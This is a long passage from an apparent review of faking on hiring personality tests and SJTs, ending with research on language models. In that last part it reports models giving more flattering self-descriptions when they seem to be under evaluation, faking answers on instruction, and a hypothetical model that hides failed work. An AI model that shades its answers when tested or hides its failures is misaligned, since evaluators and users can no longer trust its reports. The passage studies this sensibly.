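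That conclusion relies heavily on the social desirability scales. Ones and colleagues themselves found that these scales partly reflect real emotional stability and conscientiousness, so correcting for them removes some of what the employer wants to measure along with the faking. The correction was also unlikely to raise validity much. Suppose a conscientiousness score correlates .20 with performance and .43 with a social desirability scale, the average correlation Rosse and colleagues found among applicants. If the scale is unrelated to performance, correcting for it raises the validity only from .20 to .22. Few studies are large enough to detect a change that small, so the failure to find one is weak evidence that faking is harmless.

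*Effects of Impression Management and Self-Deception on the Predictive Validity of Personality Constructs* (Barrick and Mount, 1996) is more persuasive in one respect, because its subjects were real applicants. Barrick and Mount found that applicants distorted their scores on conscientiousness and emotional stability, but that this didn't weaken either trait's prediction of supervisors' ratings.

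Researchers often cite a 1992 study by Schmit and Ryan as evidence that score inflation weakens prediction. According to Peeters and Lievens, the study showed that a test predicted grades less well for students who had an incentive to misrepresent themselves. *An Examination of Test-Taking Attitudes and Response Distortion on a Personality Test* (Smith, 1997) describes the comparison differently. Schmit and Ryan asked 157 students to imagine competing for a place at a prestigious university, and offered prizes of $10 and $20 for the best performers. The personality test predicted grades worst among the students with the most positive attitudes to taking tests. Schmit and Ryan suspected that motivated students treated the questionnaire as a test of maximal performance and shaded their answers, but they didn't measure faking directly. Smith later looked for the same effect among employees and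 found none, though employees have less reason to shade their answers.

Smith also describes a 1996 experiment by Douglas, McDaniel and Snell, who told 307 students to fake and 293 to be honest, then asked the students' employers to rate their work. Validity was .15 among the honest students and −.09 among the fakers. Only 208 employers returned a rating, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Who ends up at the top

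Rosse and colleagues thought the argument about correlations left out what employers care about, which is whom they hire. They gave a personality questionnaire to 197 people applying to a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort, mostly for seasonal jobs such as housekeeper, laundry attendant and front desk clerk. They also tested 73 employees in the same jobs, who knew that management wouldn't see their answers. The questionnaire included a scale meant to detect deliberate distortion.

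The applicants scored 1.09 standard deviations higher than the employees on the distortion scale and about half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness. They also differed a great deal among themselves. Rosse and colleagues called a distortion score extreme if it was at least three standard deviations above the employees' average, and 13 percent of the 162 applicants with complete data had one. When they ranked these 162 applicants by conscientiousness, seven of the top eight had extreme distortion scores, as did nine of the top 16.

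As with coaching, the correlation can obscure this because it is calculated from everyone who took the test, including the many people no employer would hire. Suppose a test has a validity of .30, and one applicant in ten adds two standard deviations to their score by faking, regardless of their real trait level. If scores follow a bell curve, validity falls only to .26. But if an employer hires the top 5 percent, nearly four in five of those hired will be fakers. The average expected performance of everyone hired will be .40 standard deviations above the average applicant's, compared with .62 if all applicants had been honest. The employer loses more than a third of the benefit of testing, although the correlation drops by only about 14 percent.

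Both camps could therefore be right about the same applicants. But Rosse and colleagues didn't measure job performance, so they couldn't show that the seven people at the top would have been worse housekeepers. The distortion scale may also have picked up some real conscientiousness, although they chose one that earlier research had found to be relatively free of this problem.

### Comparing honest and motivated people directly

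The more direct approach is to compare validity among people who had a reason to fake with validity among similar people who didn't. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues pooled 80 such pairs of samples in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*. The motivated group was told how to respond in 55 pairs and consisted of real applicants in the other 25. Depending on the trait, validity in the motivated groups was 64 to 72 percent of that in the honest groups. It was lower among real applicants too, and the loss was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability.

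In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found that, in matched samples, validity was .27 when little was at stake and .12 when a job was at stake. Across unmatched studies the gap was much smaller, .17 against .13. The matched figures deserve more weight because unmatched studies can also differ in the jobs, the tests and the way supervisors rate people, which can hide or exaggerate an effect of faking.

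Not every recent study has found a loss of validity. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared employees with applicants at two large financial institutions, using the same test and performance measure. The applicants showed signs of impression management, but validity didn't differ significantly between the groups. The result is hard to dismiss because the samples were large (2,942 and 2,880 people). It suggests that the loss depends on the test and the job, as we would expect from the replacement model.

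On balance, the evidence now favors the view that faking weakens a test's predictions, and Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) reach the same conclusion from the meta-analyses in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*. But the typical loss of validity, about a third, is much smaller than the collapse among the Belgian students. Speer and colleagues stress that personality tests generally kept useful validity even when people were motivated to fake.

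Some of the former journal editors who wrote with Morgeson think the debate about faking distracts from a bigger problem, which is that personality tests predict job proficiency poorly. By their count, the median correlation before statistical corrections is only .10, compared with .20 for cognitive tests. Faking can't do much damage to predictions this weak, but it may be one reason they are weak, since many of the underlying studies tested job applicants.

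Nobody has assembled a comparable set of matched samples for SJTs. The loss of predictive validity might be smaller for them, because Nguyen and colleagues' students raised their would-do scores on an SJT by less than half as much as their conscientiousness scores. Loy and colleagues advise employers to treat validity evidence from low-stakes testing as provisional until they have evidence from applicants. By that standard, almost all the validity evidence in the 2007 meta-analysis of SJTs is provisional, because it comes mostly from current employees.

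## Which test designs resist faking and coaching, and at what cost?

Faking typically reduces a personality test's validity by about a third, and psychologists have tried many ways to prevent or undo this loss. Most studies judge a remedy by how much scores still rise when people fake. But a test with random scores can't be faked either, so a good remedy also has to keep the scores informative. Far fewer studies have tested whether remedies do this.

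Most research on test designs that resist faking and coaching concerns personality questionnaires. In *Impact of elaboration on responding to situational judgment test items*, Lievens and Peeters (2008) knew of no earlier published study that had tried to reduce faking on SJTs.

### Changing the question

The easiest remedy is to reword the question so that it asks candidates what they should do instead of what they would do. However, the test then measures knowledge instead of habits, and the protection is incomplete.

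Oostrom, Köbis, Ronay and Cremers (2017) also tried asking what other people would do. This wording relies on false consensus, the tendency to assume that others behave as we do. Ben might expect most people to hand in unfinished work, and he can say so without looking bad. De Leng and colleagues report in *Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting* that faking raised scores on questions worded this way by .65, only slightly less than on should-do questions (.71). A reliable employee with a low opinion of colleagues would also get a bad score.

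### Scoring rules that ignore extreme ratings

On some tests, candidates can gain points just by avoiding the ends of the rating scale. De Leng and colleagues removed this advantage by using two scoring rules from a 2011 paper by McDaniel and colleagues.

One scoring rule rescales each candidate's ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before comparing them with the experts' ratings. Clara rated the four responses to the missed deadline 7, 7, 7 and 1, and after coaching she would rate them 5, 5, 5 and 3. If she changes her ratings this way across the whole test, both sets become .58, .58, .58 and −1.73, so coaching doesn't raise her score. The rule produces no score for the student who marked 4 for everything, because that student's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.

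The other rule depends only on which half of the scale a rating falls in. The Dutch integrity test used a six-point scale with no midpoint, so every rating counted as approval or disapproval. Applicants earned a point for each rating that fell on the same side as the experts' rating.

The Dutch applicants gave the highest or lowest possible rating 52.5 percent of the time on the orientation day and 61.4 percent on the selection day. This increase is why the ordinary distance rule, unlike the two corrected rules, seemed to resist faking.

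The ordinary rule also gave the school less information about the applicants. Its scores were unrelated to honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes sincerity, fairness and modesty, while the rescaled scores correlated .17 with it on the orientation day and .24 on the selection day. Only 171 applicants completed the personality questionnaire. They did so before they knew whether they had been admitted, so faking on both measures may have raised the .24 correlation.

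Corrected scoring therefore closes a loophole and may make a test more accurate, but it doesn't stop people from faking. The half-scale rule also discards information. For 11 of the 40 responses, the experts' average was close to the middle of the scale, so a small difference in an applicant's rating could decide whether it earned a point. Not every test needs the correction. UCAT (2017), which runs an admission test for British medical schools, found little evidence that habitually giving extreme ratings had much effect on candidates' SJT performance.

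De Leng and colleagues also found that applicants raised their scores less on undesirable responses than on desirable ones. The rise was .15 versus .27 with rescaled ratings, and .04 versus .46 with the half-scale rule. Undesirable responses also accounted for most of the link with honesty-humility. On the selection day, rescaled scores correlated .30 with the trait when based on undesirable responses and .08 when based on desirable ones.

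One explanation is that people agree more about what not to do than about what to do, so judging bad responses is closer to a test of knowledge. Developers could therefore give more weight to judgments of bad responses. But De Leng and colleagues had predicted more faking on the bad responses, and they want other researchers to replicate the result.

### Ranking instead of rating

Candidates who rate each response separately can mark every sensible-sounding one as very effective. If they have to rank the responses without ties, they must decide which sensible response the experts would put first.

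George compared the two formats with 583 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some took an SJT that measured agreeableness (A in the table) and conscientiousness (C), and others described themselves on an ordinary personality questionnaire. Some answered honestly, while others imagined they were applying for a job and tried to make the best impression.

| Format | Effect of faking (d) | Internal consistency when honest |
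|---|---|---|
| SJT, ranking | A −.02, C −.22 | A .57, C .60 |
| SJT, rating | A .26, C .22 | A .85, C .84 |
| Self-description, five-point scale | A .68, C 1.00 | A .89, C .91 |
| Self-description, true or false | A .75, C .79 | A .82, C .84 |

People who faked gained nothing on the ranking test, but it had lower internal consistency, which suggests noisier scores. Noise shrinks every difference between groups, but not by enough to explain this result. If people could fake both SJTs equally well, the extra noise would have reduced the effect from about .24 to about .20, not to zero or below. The figures are uncertain, since only 267 people took the SJTs and George divided them into four groups. The difference between ranking and rating was statistically significant for conscientiousness but not for agreeableness.

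George also checked whether the scores of people who faked were correlated with helpful behavior at work. For conscientiousness scores, the correlation was .16 in the ranking format, .48 in the rating format and .56 in the five-point questionnaire, so the format that best resisted faking also predicted helpful behavior least well. George suggests that the ability to fake may itself be worth measuring.

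The data aren't good enough to settle this. Participants rated their own behavior at work, although George asked them to rate it as a supervisor would. Reported misconduct also correlated −.63 with scores on a reasoning test, which is implausibly strong. Inattentive participants could have produced this pattern by doing badly on the reasoning test and answering the misconduct questions carelessly. They may have inflated the other correlations too.

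### Making people explain their answers

Lievens and Peeters tested whether people fake less when they have to give reasons. They gave 247 Belgian students a shortened version of the earlier test about student life. Students usually knew eight of its 16 situations from experience, but not the other eight. The researchers randomly assigned each student to answer honestly or to fake, and either to just choose a response or to also write down why. Those who gave reasons wrote 18 words per item on average. The table gives average scores out of 8.

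| Situations | Instruction | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Honest | 3.69 | 4.17 |
| | Faking | 5.97 | 5.41 |
| Unfamiliar | Honest | 4.22 | 4.22 |
| | Faking | 5.17 | 5.43 |

In familiar situations, giving reasons reduced the effect of faking from 1.04 to .61. Almost half of that reduction came from honest students scoring higher, although Lievens and Peeters emphasize that the fakers scored lower. In unfamiliar situations, the gap between fakers and honest students grew slightly.

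Lievens and Peeters took the idea of asking for reasons from social psychology. Someone who has to explain why they would plan their work may remember times when they didn't, and then answer more honestly. This requires relevant memories, which would explain why asking for reasons worked only in familiar situations. It is less clear why such memories would stop students who had been told to fake. Lievens and Peeters suggest that writing reasons may also take up mental effort that people need for faking.

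The reported share of fakers in the top fifth was 85 percent when students gave no reasons for their answers and 68 percent when they did. These figures overstate the benefit of asking for reasons. Many students had the same score on the eight familiar items, so the cutoff for the top fifth was 7 points without reasons and 6 with them. If the cutoff is 7 for both groups, the share of fakers falls only from 85 to 80 percent, and if it is 6, the share falls from 78 to 68 percent.

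Other researchers found that asking for specific examples had larger effects on questionnaires about people's past, lowering average scores by .7 to .8 standard deviations. An employer can check whether someone led a team, but not whether they would plan their work in an imaginary situation.

Asking candidates to give reasons for their answers makes a test longer, and it may not help with candidates who have no experience of the situations, such as school leavers applying to study medicine. Lievens and Peeters also didn't test whether giving reasons makes scores better at predicting performance.

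### Writing new versions of a test

Developers can write a new version of the test for each sitting so that coaches can't teach the answers. But if the versions measure different things, a candidate's result will depend on which one they took.

Lievens's *Assessing Medical Students' Interpersonal Skills and Their Predictive Value* gives an example item from the Flemish entrance examination. A patient refuses to take painkillers, and the physician can ask what else might relieve the pain, present the scientific evidence, agree for now but stress the importance of physiotherapy, or tell her to change her attitude. To write a very similar item for another version of the test, a developer could have a patient refuse sleeping pills and reword the same four responses. A looser copy might still have a patient refuse treatment but change the setting and the responses. The developer could also write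 a large pool of items and assign them to versions at random.

*Situational judgment tests in high-stakes settings* (Lievens and Sackett, 2007) compared three ways of creating alternate versions of a test, using data from 3,361 people in real selection. Even small changes to the context made scores on the two versions noticeably less consistent. Lievens gives correlations between versions of .68 for close copies of items, .56 for items based on the same incidents and .34 for random assignment. For comparison, scores on the cognitive test correlated between .62 and .70.

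These differences strongly affect whether a candidate who passes one version would also pass the other. If 30 percent pass each version and scores follow a bell curve, about 45 percent of those who pass one would pass the other when the correlation is .34, and about 62 percent when it is .68. The true consistency may be somewhat higher, because people who take an entrance examination twice have usually failed the first time, and their scores vary less than those of all candidates.

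Context matters a great deal even though Krumm and colleagues' participants could answer many items without reading the situation. This is probably because they relied on the response options to find the answer, and a new context usually requires new options.

Close copies give the most consistent scores but the least protection, since a candidate who has learned to answer the painkiller question can probably answer the one about sleeping pills. If developers write more varied versions, they need statistical adjustments to make the scores comparable. UCAT's analysis of six versions of its SJT concluded that this adjustment was a priority. Keeping only the items that best reflected the main quality being measured improved the test's predictions on two versions but worsened them on the other four.

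### Choosing between equally attractive statements

In forced-choice questionnaires, people choose between statements that sound equally good but describe different traits, such as "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm when others panic", so those who want to look good can't claim both.

George's review of earlier research describes promising results for forced-choice questionnaires. In a 2000 experiment by Jackson, Wroblewski and Ashton, trying to impress an employer raised scores only a third as much on a forced-choice questionnaire as on an ordinary one. Cao and Drasgow's 2019 review found a difference of just .06 between forced-choice scores at low and high stakes.

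But Lievens and Peeters cite a 2006 study by Heggestad and colleagues in which the forced-choice format kept average scores from rising, yet faking distorted individual scores as much as on an ordinary questionnaire. If some people exaggerate their diligence at the expense of their calmness and others do the opposite, their ranking could change while the averages stay nearly the same.

The simplest forced-choice format also makes it hard to compare people. If each of 20 choices gives one point to diligence or calmness, everyone's two scores add up to 20, so someone with a great deal of both traits can get the same scores as someone with very little of either. Statistical models can solve this problem, and the American military uses forced-choice tests, but George notes that the models require expertise and often large samples. Statements that sound equally attractive in general may also differ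 in appeal for a particular job. Applicants for air traffic control jobs, for example, can guess that calmness matters.

SJTs can adopt only part of this approach, because a scoring key requires some responses to be better than others. Developers can make all the responses sound reasonable, but experts may then disagree about which is best. The developers of the Indonesian surgical test dropped some scenarios because of such disagreement.

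### Why lie scales failed

Employers can also try to detect faking and correct for it afterwards. Social desirability scales, sometimes called lie scales, contain flattering statements that are rarely true, such as "I have never told a lie." Applicants who agree with many of these statements get a high score, and the employer can reject them or lower their other scores.

An unusually honest person and a liar can give the same answers on a scale of this kind. George's participants completed one before receiving any instruction to fake, and their scores still correlated .24 with conscientiousness, .39 with self-reported helpfulness at work and −.33 with self-reported misconduct. Some participants may have flattered themselves on all these measures, but their scores can't have reflected instructions they hadn't yet seen.

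A correction removes the part of a personality score that the lie scale predicts. For the earlier example of a conscientiousness score that correlates .20 with job performance and .43 with the lie scale, the validity after correction is

(.20 − .43r) ÷ √(1 − .43²)

where r is the correlation between the lie scale and job performance. The small gain to .22 depends on r being 0. If r is .05, the gain disappears, and if r is .15, validity falls to .15.

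On average r is close to 0, but some of the real traits behind a high score may help people in certain jobs. De Leng and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ingold and colleagues in which people who faked more performed better at work. If a lie scale identifies such people, correcting scores for it removes useful information.

People can also fake the lie scale. A careful faker may claim only the qualities the job requires and avoid implausible virtues. George cites Ellingson, Sackett and Hough (1999), who concluded that corrected scores don't come close to the scores people get when they answer honestly.

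Extreme ratings are no more reliable as a sign of faking. The Dutch applicants gave them more than half the time even on the orientation day, when they had little reason to fake, so a rule that relies on them could easily flag honest people.

### Warning people not to fake

A test can begin with a warning that the employer can identify fakers and will penalize them. Lievens and Peeters report that combining these two threats lowered scores on personality tests and similar measures by about .25 standard deviations. The effect is modest, but adding the warning costs almost nothing.

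Warnings can also distort answers in the opposite direction. In a 2004 study, they lowered validity in some customer service settings. Lievens and Peeters suggest that applicants may understate their good qualities to avoid looking like fakers. Some researchers have tried warning only people whose answers look suspicious and then letting them retake the questions, but George points out that honest people who gave extreme answers may tone them down. Warnings are also largely a bluff if testers can't reliably detect faking.

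### Open answers and role-plays

Open questions, which ask people to write or say what they would do, take more knowledge to answer well than multiple-choice questions, because people have to come up with a good response instead of recognizing one in a list. But Buehl and colleagues' interviews showed that open questions don't prevent faking. People who know what a good response is can still say they would do it when they wouldn't.

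A role-play resists coaching even more. If an actor played the patient who refuses painkillers, Clara's trick of choosing the response in which the doctor asks a question would get her through only one sentence before the patient replied. To raise her score, a coach would have to teach her some of what Emma learned about calming patients.

Actors and examiners make role-plays expensive, and examiners may disagree about what they saw. The Flemish examination had more than 4,000 candidates a year, and Lievens lists logistics and costs as the reasons for replacing its filmed SJT with a written one.

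### Hiding the key, raising the effort or observing behavior

New versions, forced choice and subtler response options all work by hiding the scoring key, so they protect a test only while candidates can't work out which answers earn credit, and coaches are paid to work those out. Lie scales also depend on secrecy, because a candidate who recognizes the questions can avoid being flagged. Questions that ask what a candidate should do give credit for knowing the key, rather than hiding it or trying to stop candidates from using it.

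Asking candidates for written reasons or rankings makes faking harder. The experiments may overstate the effect, because the participants had little to gain from a high score. A candidate who has prepared for months to get into medical school will probably put more effort into a convincing answer than a student volunteer. Warning candidates that faking will be punished can also discourage it, but the warning becomes less effective if they find out that nobody can tell who is faking.

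Role-plays let examiners observe behavior directly, so candidates can't get by on knowledge alone. But candidates know they are being watched, so examiners see maximal performance, which is how candidates act when they are trying their best. A clerk who would steal from the stockroom can politely decline the scarf in a role-play, just as on a written test. To learn what the clerk usually does, the employer would have to check the stock after shifts when the clerk didn't expect a check.

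## Do language models know the approved answer, and do they shade their self-descriptions towards it?

After the test, a clerk works in a stockroom that the employer can check. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, does both its work and its tests by generating text in response to prompts. Developers train it first on huge amounts of text, then to follow instructions and be helpful. Its score on a personality questionnaire or an SJT could reflect how it behaves at work, or only what it has learned about good answers.

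### What would count as a disposition in a model?

*Personality testing of large language models* quotes a definition of human personality as a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic." An evaluator can define a model's disposition more narrowly, without settling what goes on inside the model, as a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including ones that give no hint of a test. For example, a model disposed to honesty would tell a programmer that code it wrote had failed, whether the programmer was a customer or a researcher posing as one.

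Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) make a narrower claim in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They treat questionnaire scores only as tendencies to respond in certain ways to standardized prompts. These tendencies need not carry over to the model's other behavior.

The comparison with job applicants is loose. Peeters and Lievens could ask half of the Belgian students to be honest because the students knew what they did when they had too much work. A model usually takes the test with no memory of its conversations with users, so its self-description isn't a report of what it remembers doing, and asking it to be honest doesn't guarantee an honest baseline.

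If the prompt describes a shy accountant or a ruthless manager, a model can also answer the questionnaire as that person would, so its score depends on both the model and the prompt.

Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, each in a new conversation, which avoids the practice effects that complicated Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on people. But repetition removes only chance variation, so a model that has learned the approved answer without having the disposition can still give that answer consistently.

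A coach can tell Clara which answers to mark without changing how she treats patients. The biggest difference with a language model is that developers adjust the model itself, so training that raises its test scores may also change how it behaves. A model's very flattering self-description could therefore be accurate.

### Do human questionnaires measure the same thing in models?

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, first posted in 2023) argues that these tests aren't valid for language models. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence. Models often agreed with opposite statements, such as "I am extrovert" and "I am introvert". When they played different people, their answers also didn't separate the Big Five, the broad personality traits that psychologists find in human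 answers.

A respondent who agrees with opposite statements can get an ordinary score. Questionnaires reverse the scoring for one of the two statements, so strongly agreeing with both "I am outgoing" and "I am shy" gives a score in the middle of the scale. A person with that score is probably neither very outgoing nor very shy, but a model may get it only because it agrees with everything.

Popa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues in which rewording the prompt or reordering the response options substantially changed models' scores. Yost and colleagues cite evidence that models may have seen the standard questionnaires during training, and a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which general statements gave misleading profiles compared with questions based on realistic user requests.

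Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude in *The Personality Trap* that several studies support the validity and reliability of personality tests for models, although they also list three that argue against self-report tests.

Yost and colleagues replaced self-descriptions with scenarios from police work. Each scenario offered six reasonable responses, each representing a different personality trait. They analyzed about four million answers from models playing invented police officers. The answers were stable across repeated runs, and the trait scores correlated with results on separate tests of truthfulness and emotional understanding, so the scores carried some information beyond the scenarios. But the scores described the officers the models were playing, and the main results come from one small model.

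Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, argue that a model's scores should be plausible, and that its answers should vary and its traits relate to one another as they do in people. This standard makes sense for researchers who want models to stand in for human participants. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will lie needs its score to predict lying, even if its traits aren't organized like a person's. Writing a questionnaire specifically for models doesn't guarantee that its scores will predict behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) still found a mismatch between the two.

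### How well do models know the scoring key?

Here, a model knows a scoring key if it reliably picks the responses that earn credit. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, using five chatbots and a teamwork SJT. The key wasn't public, so the chatbots couldn't have copied it. They picked the best and worst of four responses to each of 12 situations, for a total score between −24 and +24.

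Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest-scoring chatbot, averaged 19.4 over ten runs, and Gemini, the lowest, averaged 13.9. The 276 applicants for pilot training who took the same test had good reason to do well, but they averaged 14.2, about 1.6 standard deviations below Claude. When the chatbots missed the credited response, they usually chose the one that the experts had ranked next. But in one situation, none of the five chatbots ever chose the best response, while 59 percent of the applicants did.

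In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests in the same format. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in the original studies. Two of the tests have questions about what the test-taker would think or do, rather than which response is best or what someone is feeling. The models averaged 86 and 75 percent on these two and between 78 and 85 percent on the others. The tests have different items, so the comparison is rough, but the models clearly still scored well when asked what they would think or do.

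Some of these items are available online, so models may have seen them in training. Schlegel and colleagues also corrected ChatGPT-4's mistakes on the original tests, then had it write new scenarios and answers. People found the new tests about as hard as the old ones, and raters judged 88 percent of the new scenarios not highly similar to any original. So ChatGPT-4 was doing more than repeating answers it had seen.

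More recent models still make mistakes. In April 2026, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Professionalism*, gave six free chatbots the official practice paper for an SJT that British doctors take when they apply for specialty training. The chatbots averaged 66 percent, although the answer key had been online since 2023. They averaged 80 percent on the half of the questions that ask for the three best responses out of eight or more, and 57 percent on the half that ask for a complete ranking.

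The scoring explains part of that gap. A response earns a mark only if it is ranked exactly where the panel put it, so swapping two neighbors in a list of five loses two of the five marks. Random guessing would score about 21 percent on the ranking questions and at most 38 percent on the others. The chatbots scored far above chance on both, but were better at recognizing acceptable responses than at reproducing the panel's order. Ahmed and colleagues tested each chatbot once and had no human comparison group.

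Tests of character often require only coarse knowledge, such as knowing that an employer disapproves of theft. Okada and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable 100 personality adjectives are in an adult. Each model's ratings correlated at .95 with average ratings from large samples of people.

### What a "should do" test can't separate

Suppose one model tells users when its work has failed and another hides the failure. Both take a 100-item test that asks what an assistant should do, and each has a 95 percent chance of getting any item right. On a single run, each score will typically be about two points off 95 by chance. Averaging thousands of runs will remove almost all of that error and bring both scores very close to 95, but they still can't show which model hides its failures.

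Should-do tests can predict people's performance because applicants differ in what they know. If all the models being compared know nearly every answer, their scores will differ little, and mostly on close calls, such as whether to speak to a colleague before going to the manager. Those differences may have little to do with honesty.

Implicit trait policies have the same problem. Henry revealed that he was disagreeable by rating blunt responses as effective. If a model's ratings closely match the average person's, we can't infer its tendencies from them in this way.

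Asking a model what it would do may not help. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), six models read about someone who witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the offender from a stranger to a family member. The models had to say whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they would report it.

All six models nearly always answered that reporting the offender was right, with median rates above 90 percent. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. For a burglary by the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting is right but that people wouldn't do it. When asked about themselves, the models gave answers closer to what they had called right than to what they had predicted people would do.

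The medical school candidates' results were similarly hard to interpret, since the wording made no meaningful difference to their average scores. The models might really report the crime, or they might treat a question about themselves as a question about what is right. A model also has no best friend to lose by reporting it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures what a model recommends to a character in a story separately from what it does when it has to act itself.

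### Telling a model to fake

Okada and colleagues adapted the classic faking experiment to models. They wrote descriptions of 50 imaginary people with specified Big Five profiles, then had nine models answer as each person under two instructions, one to be as honest as possible and the other to make the best possible impression. Since the researchers had written the profiles, they could check whether the answers matched them.

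Each model responded to the same 60 statements about oneself in two formats. In the first, it rated each statement on an ordinary rating scale. In the second, a forced-choice version, the statements came in 30 pairs, and the model chose which statement in each pair fitted better and indicated by how much. The statements in a pair were almost equally desirable, for example "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", or "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". The largest gap within any pair was .18 on a desirability scale from 1 to 9.

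On the rating scale, the instruction to impress shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

The other 41 shifts may not have been zero, because with 50 imaginary people and a strict correction for the number of comparisons, a shift had to reach an effect size of roughly .5 to be significant. Okada and colleagues treat effects up to .2 as negligible and effects between .2 and .5 as possibly acceptable. With matched pairs, most models fell in these two ranges, but some kept a noticeable bias.

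Okada and colleagues also calculate effect size differently from the usual d. They divide the average shift by how much the shifts vary across imaginary people, instead of by how much the scores vary. If honest and faked scores correlate .9 and are equally spread out, a shift of .5 on the usual scale becomes about 1.1 on theirs. They describe the rating-scale effects as comparable to those of people who fake on request, but warn that the human figures come from many different tests and settings.

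Under honest instructions, scores from matched pairs mostly correlated at least .50 with the profiles the researchers had written. The rating scale's correlations were often higher, perhaps partly because it collected 60 answers rather than 30. Matched pairs thus greatly reduced faking but were somewhat less accurate. Because these correlations come from honest instructions, they don't show whether faking changes how individuals rank, which can happen in human forced-choice tests even when average scores barely move.

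Recovering a profile from a prompt is also easier than discovering a disposition. Each description listed personality adjectives, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show how strongly they applied. A model could match these to the questionnaire mainly by understanding the words. The experiment shows that matched pairs can detect a character described in the prompt, but not that they can detect one the model acquired in training.

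### Giving a model a reason to fake

Models instructed to make a good impression don't have to infer what is wanted. Popa and colleagues instead described situations in which certain answers would be useful, without telling the models how to respond. They tested seven models on the three Dark Triad traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism and psychopathy.

For each trait, the test had about 1,000 situations with four responses each, two typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. A model's score was the percentage of situations in which it chose a high-trait response. The baseline prompt included a promise that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them.

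| Situation in the prompt | Typical change from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Applying for a job at a psychological treatment center | Machiavellianism and narcissism fell in most models |
| Court review of readiness to return to society | Smaller falls, with a few slight rises |
| Applying for a leadership job that involves harming employees' interests | Machiavellianism and narcissism rose in most models |
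| Forensic examination that could lead to treatment instead of punishment | Mixed |
| The leadership job, with an instruction to appear ruthless | Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models |
| The forensic examination, with an instruction to appear severely impaired | Substantial rises, but smaller than for the leadership job |

Psychopathy scores changed less consistently when the prompt gave no instruction. Many were near zero at baseline, so they had little room to fall.

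The rises of more than 70 points mostly show that the models follow instructions, since a prompt that asks for a "ruthless strategic profile" nearly names the trait. Popa and colleagues point out that the rises also show the models could produce high scores, so inability doesn't explain the weaker effects of the situation alone. GPT-4.1 sometimes gave no usable answer, probably because of safety mechanisms. Under the explicit instructions, its rate of missing answers reached 37 to 61 percent, mainly in the forensic examination.

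The smaller shifts are more interesting because the models had to work out from the situation which answers would help. But a model that can adopt personas may produce the same shifts without trying to get the job. A prompt about a treatment center may lead it to answer as a caring professional, and one about harming employees' interests may lead it to answer as a tough manager. A prompt that described the same workplaces without an assessment could help distinguish role-playing from faking, but Popa and colleagues didn't include one.

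### Shading without being asked

In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues looked for faking without giving models any instruction or imaginary job. They varied how many personality questions a model saw at once. A single question could come up in any conversation, but 20 in a row look like a questionnaire.

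When the models saw more questions together, their answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports that the bias was larger in newer models. Amidei and colleagues conclude that questionnaires may partly measure this bias rather than stable traits.

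A model's self-description shifts with the number of questions the researcher asks at once. Salecha and colleagues think this happens because models infer they are being evaluated. A simpler explanation for part of the shift might be that a model answering many questions in one reply keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the first few are slightly flattering, the rest may be too.

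Later work suggests that training to follow instructions contributes to the bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people with eleven models, only some of which had this training. Respondents judged people from short descriptions that varied details such as gender and race, and never had to state their views about a group. This usually makes people's answers less guarded because it hides the purpose of the study. Desirability effects were still particularly strong in the models trained to follow instructions, especially for gender and race, which bias tests commonly cover.

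A desirable profile isn't by itself evidence of shading. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports Big Five scores on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over 20 runs. GPT-5 scored 4.69 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, a gap of about 1.6 human standard deviations. It also scored about one standard deviation lower than people on neuroticism. Agreeing with every item would have put both scores nearer the middle of the scale.

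But GPT-5 may really work more carefully than most people, and not all of its scores were flattering. Its extraversion score was 3.10, close to the human average of 3.18, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 3.78. The stronger evidence of shading is that the same model answers differently when only the number of questions changes. At least one of its self-descriptions must then be inaccurate, but the questionnaire can't show which is closer to how the model behaves at work.

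## Do a model's test answers forecast what it does?

Sackett and colleagues could estimate the validity of SJTs because researchers had compared people's scores with ratings of their work. Language models have no supervisors to rate their work, so researchers have to choose what to compare a model's test answers with. They have used the advice the model gives, its behavior in psychological experiments, its scores on other tests and its conduct in simulated jobs.

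### Self-descriptions and advice

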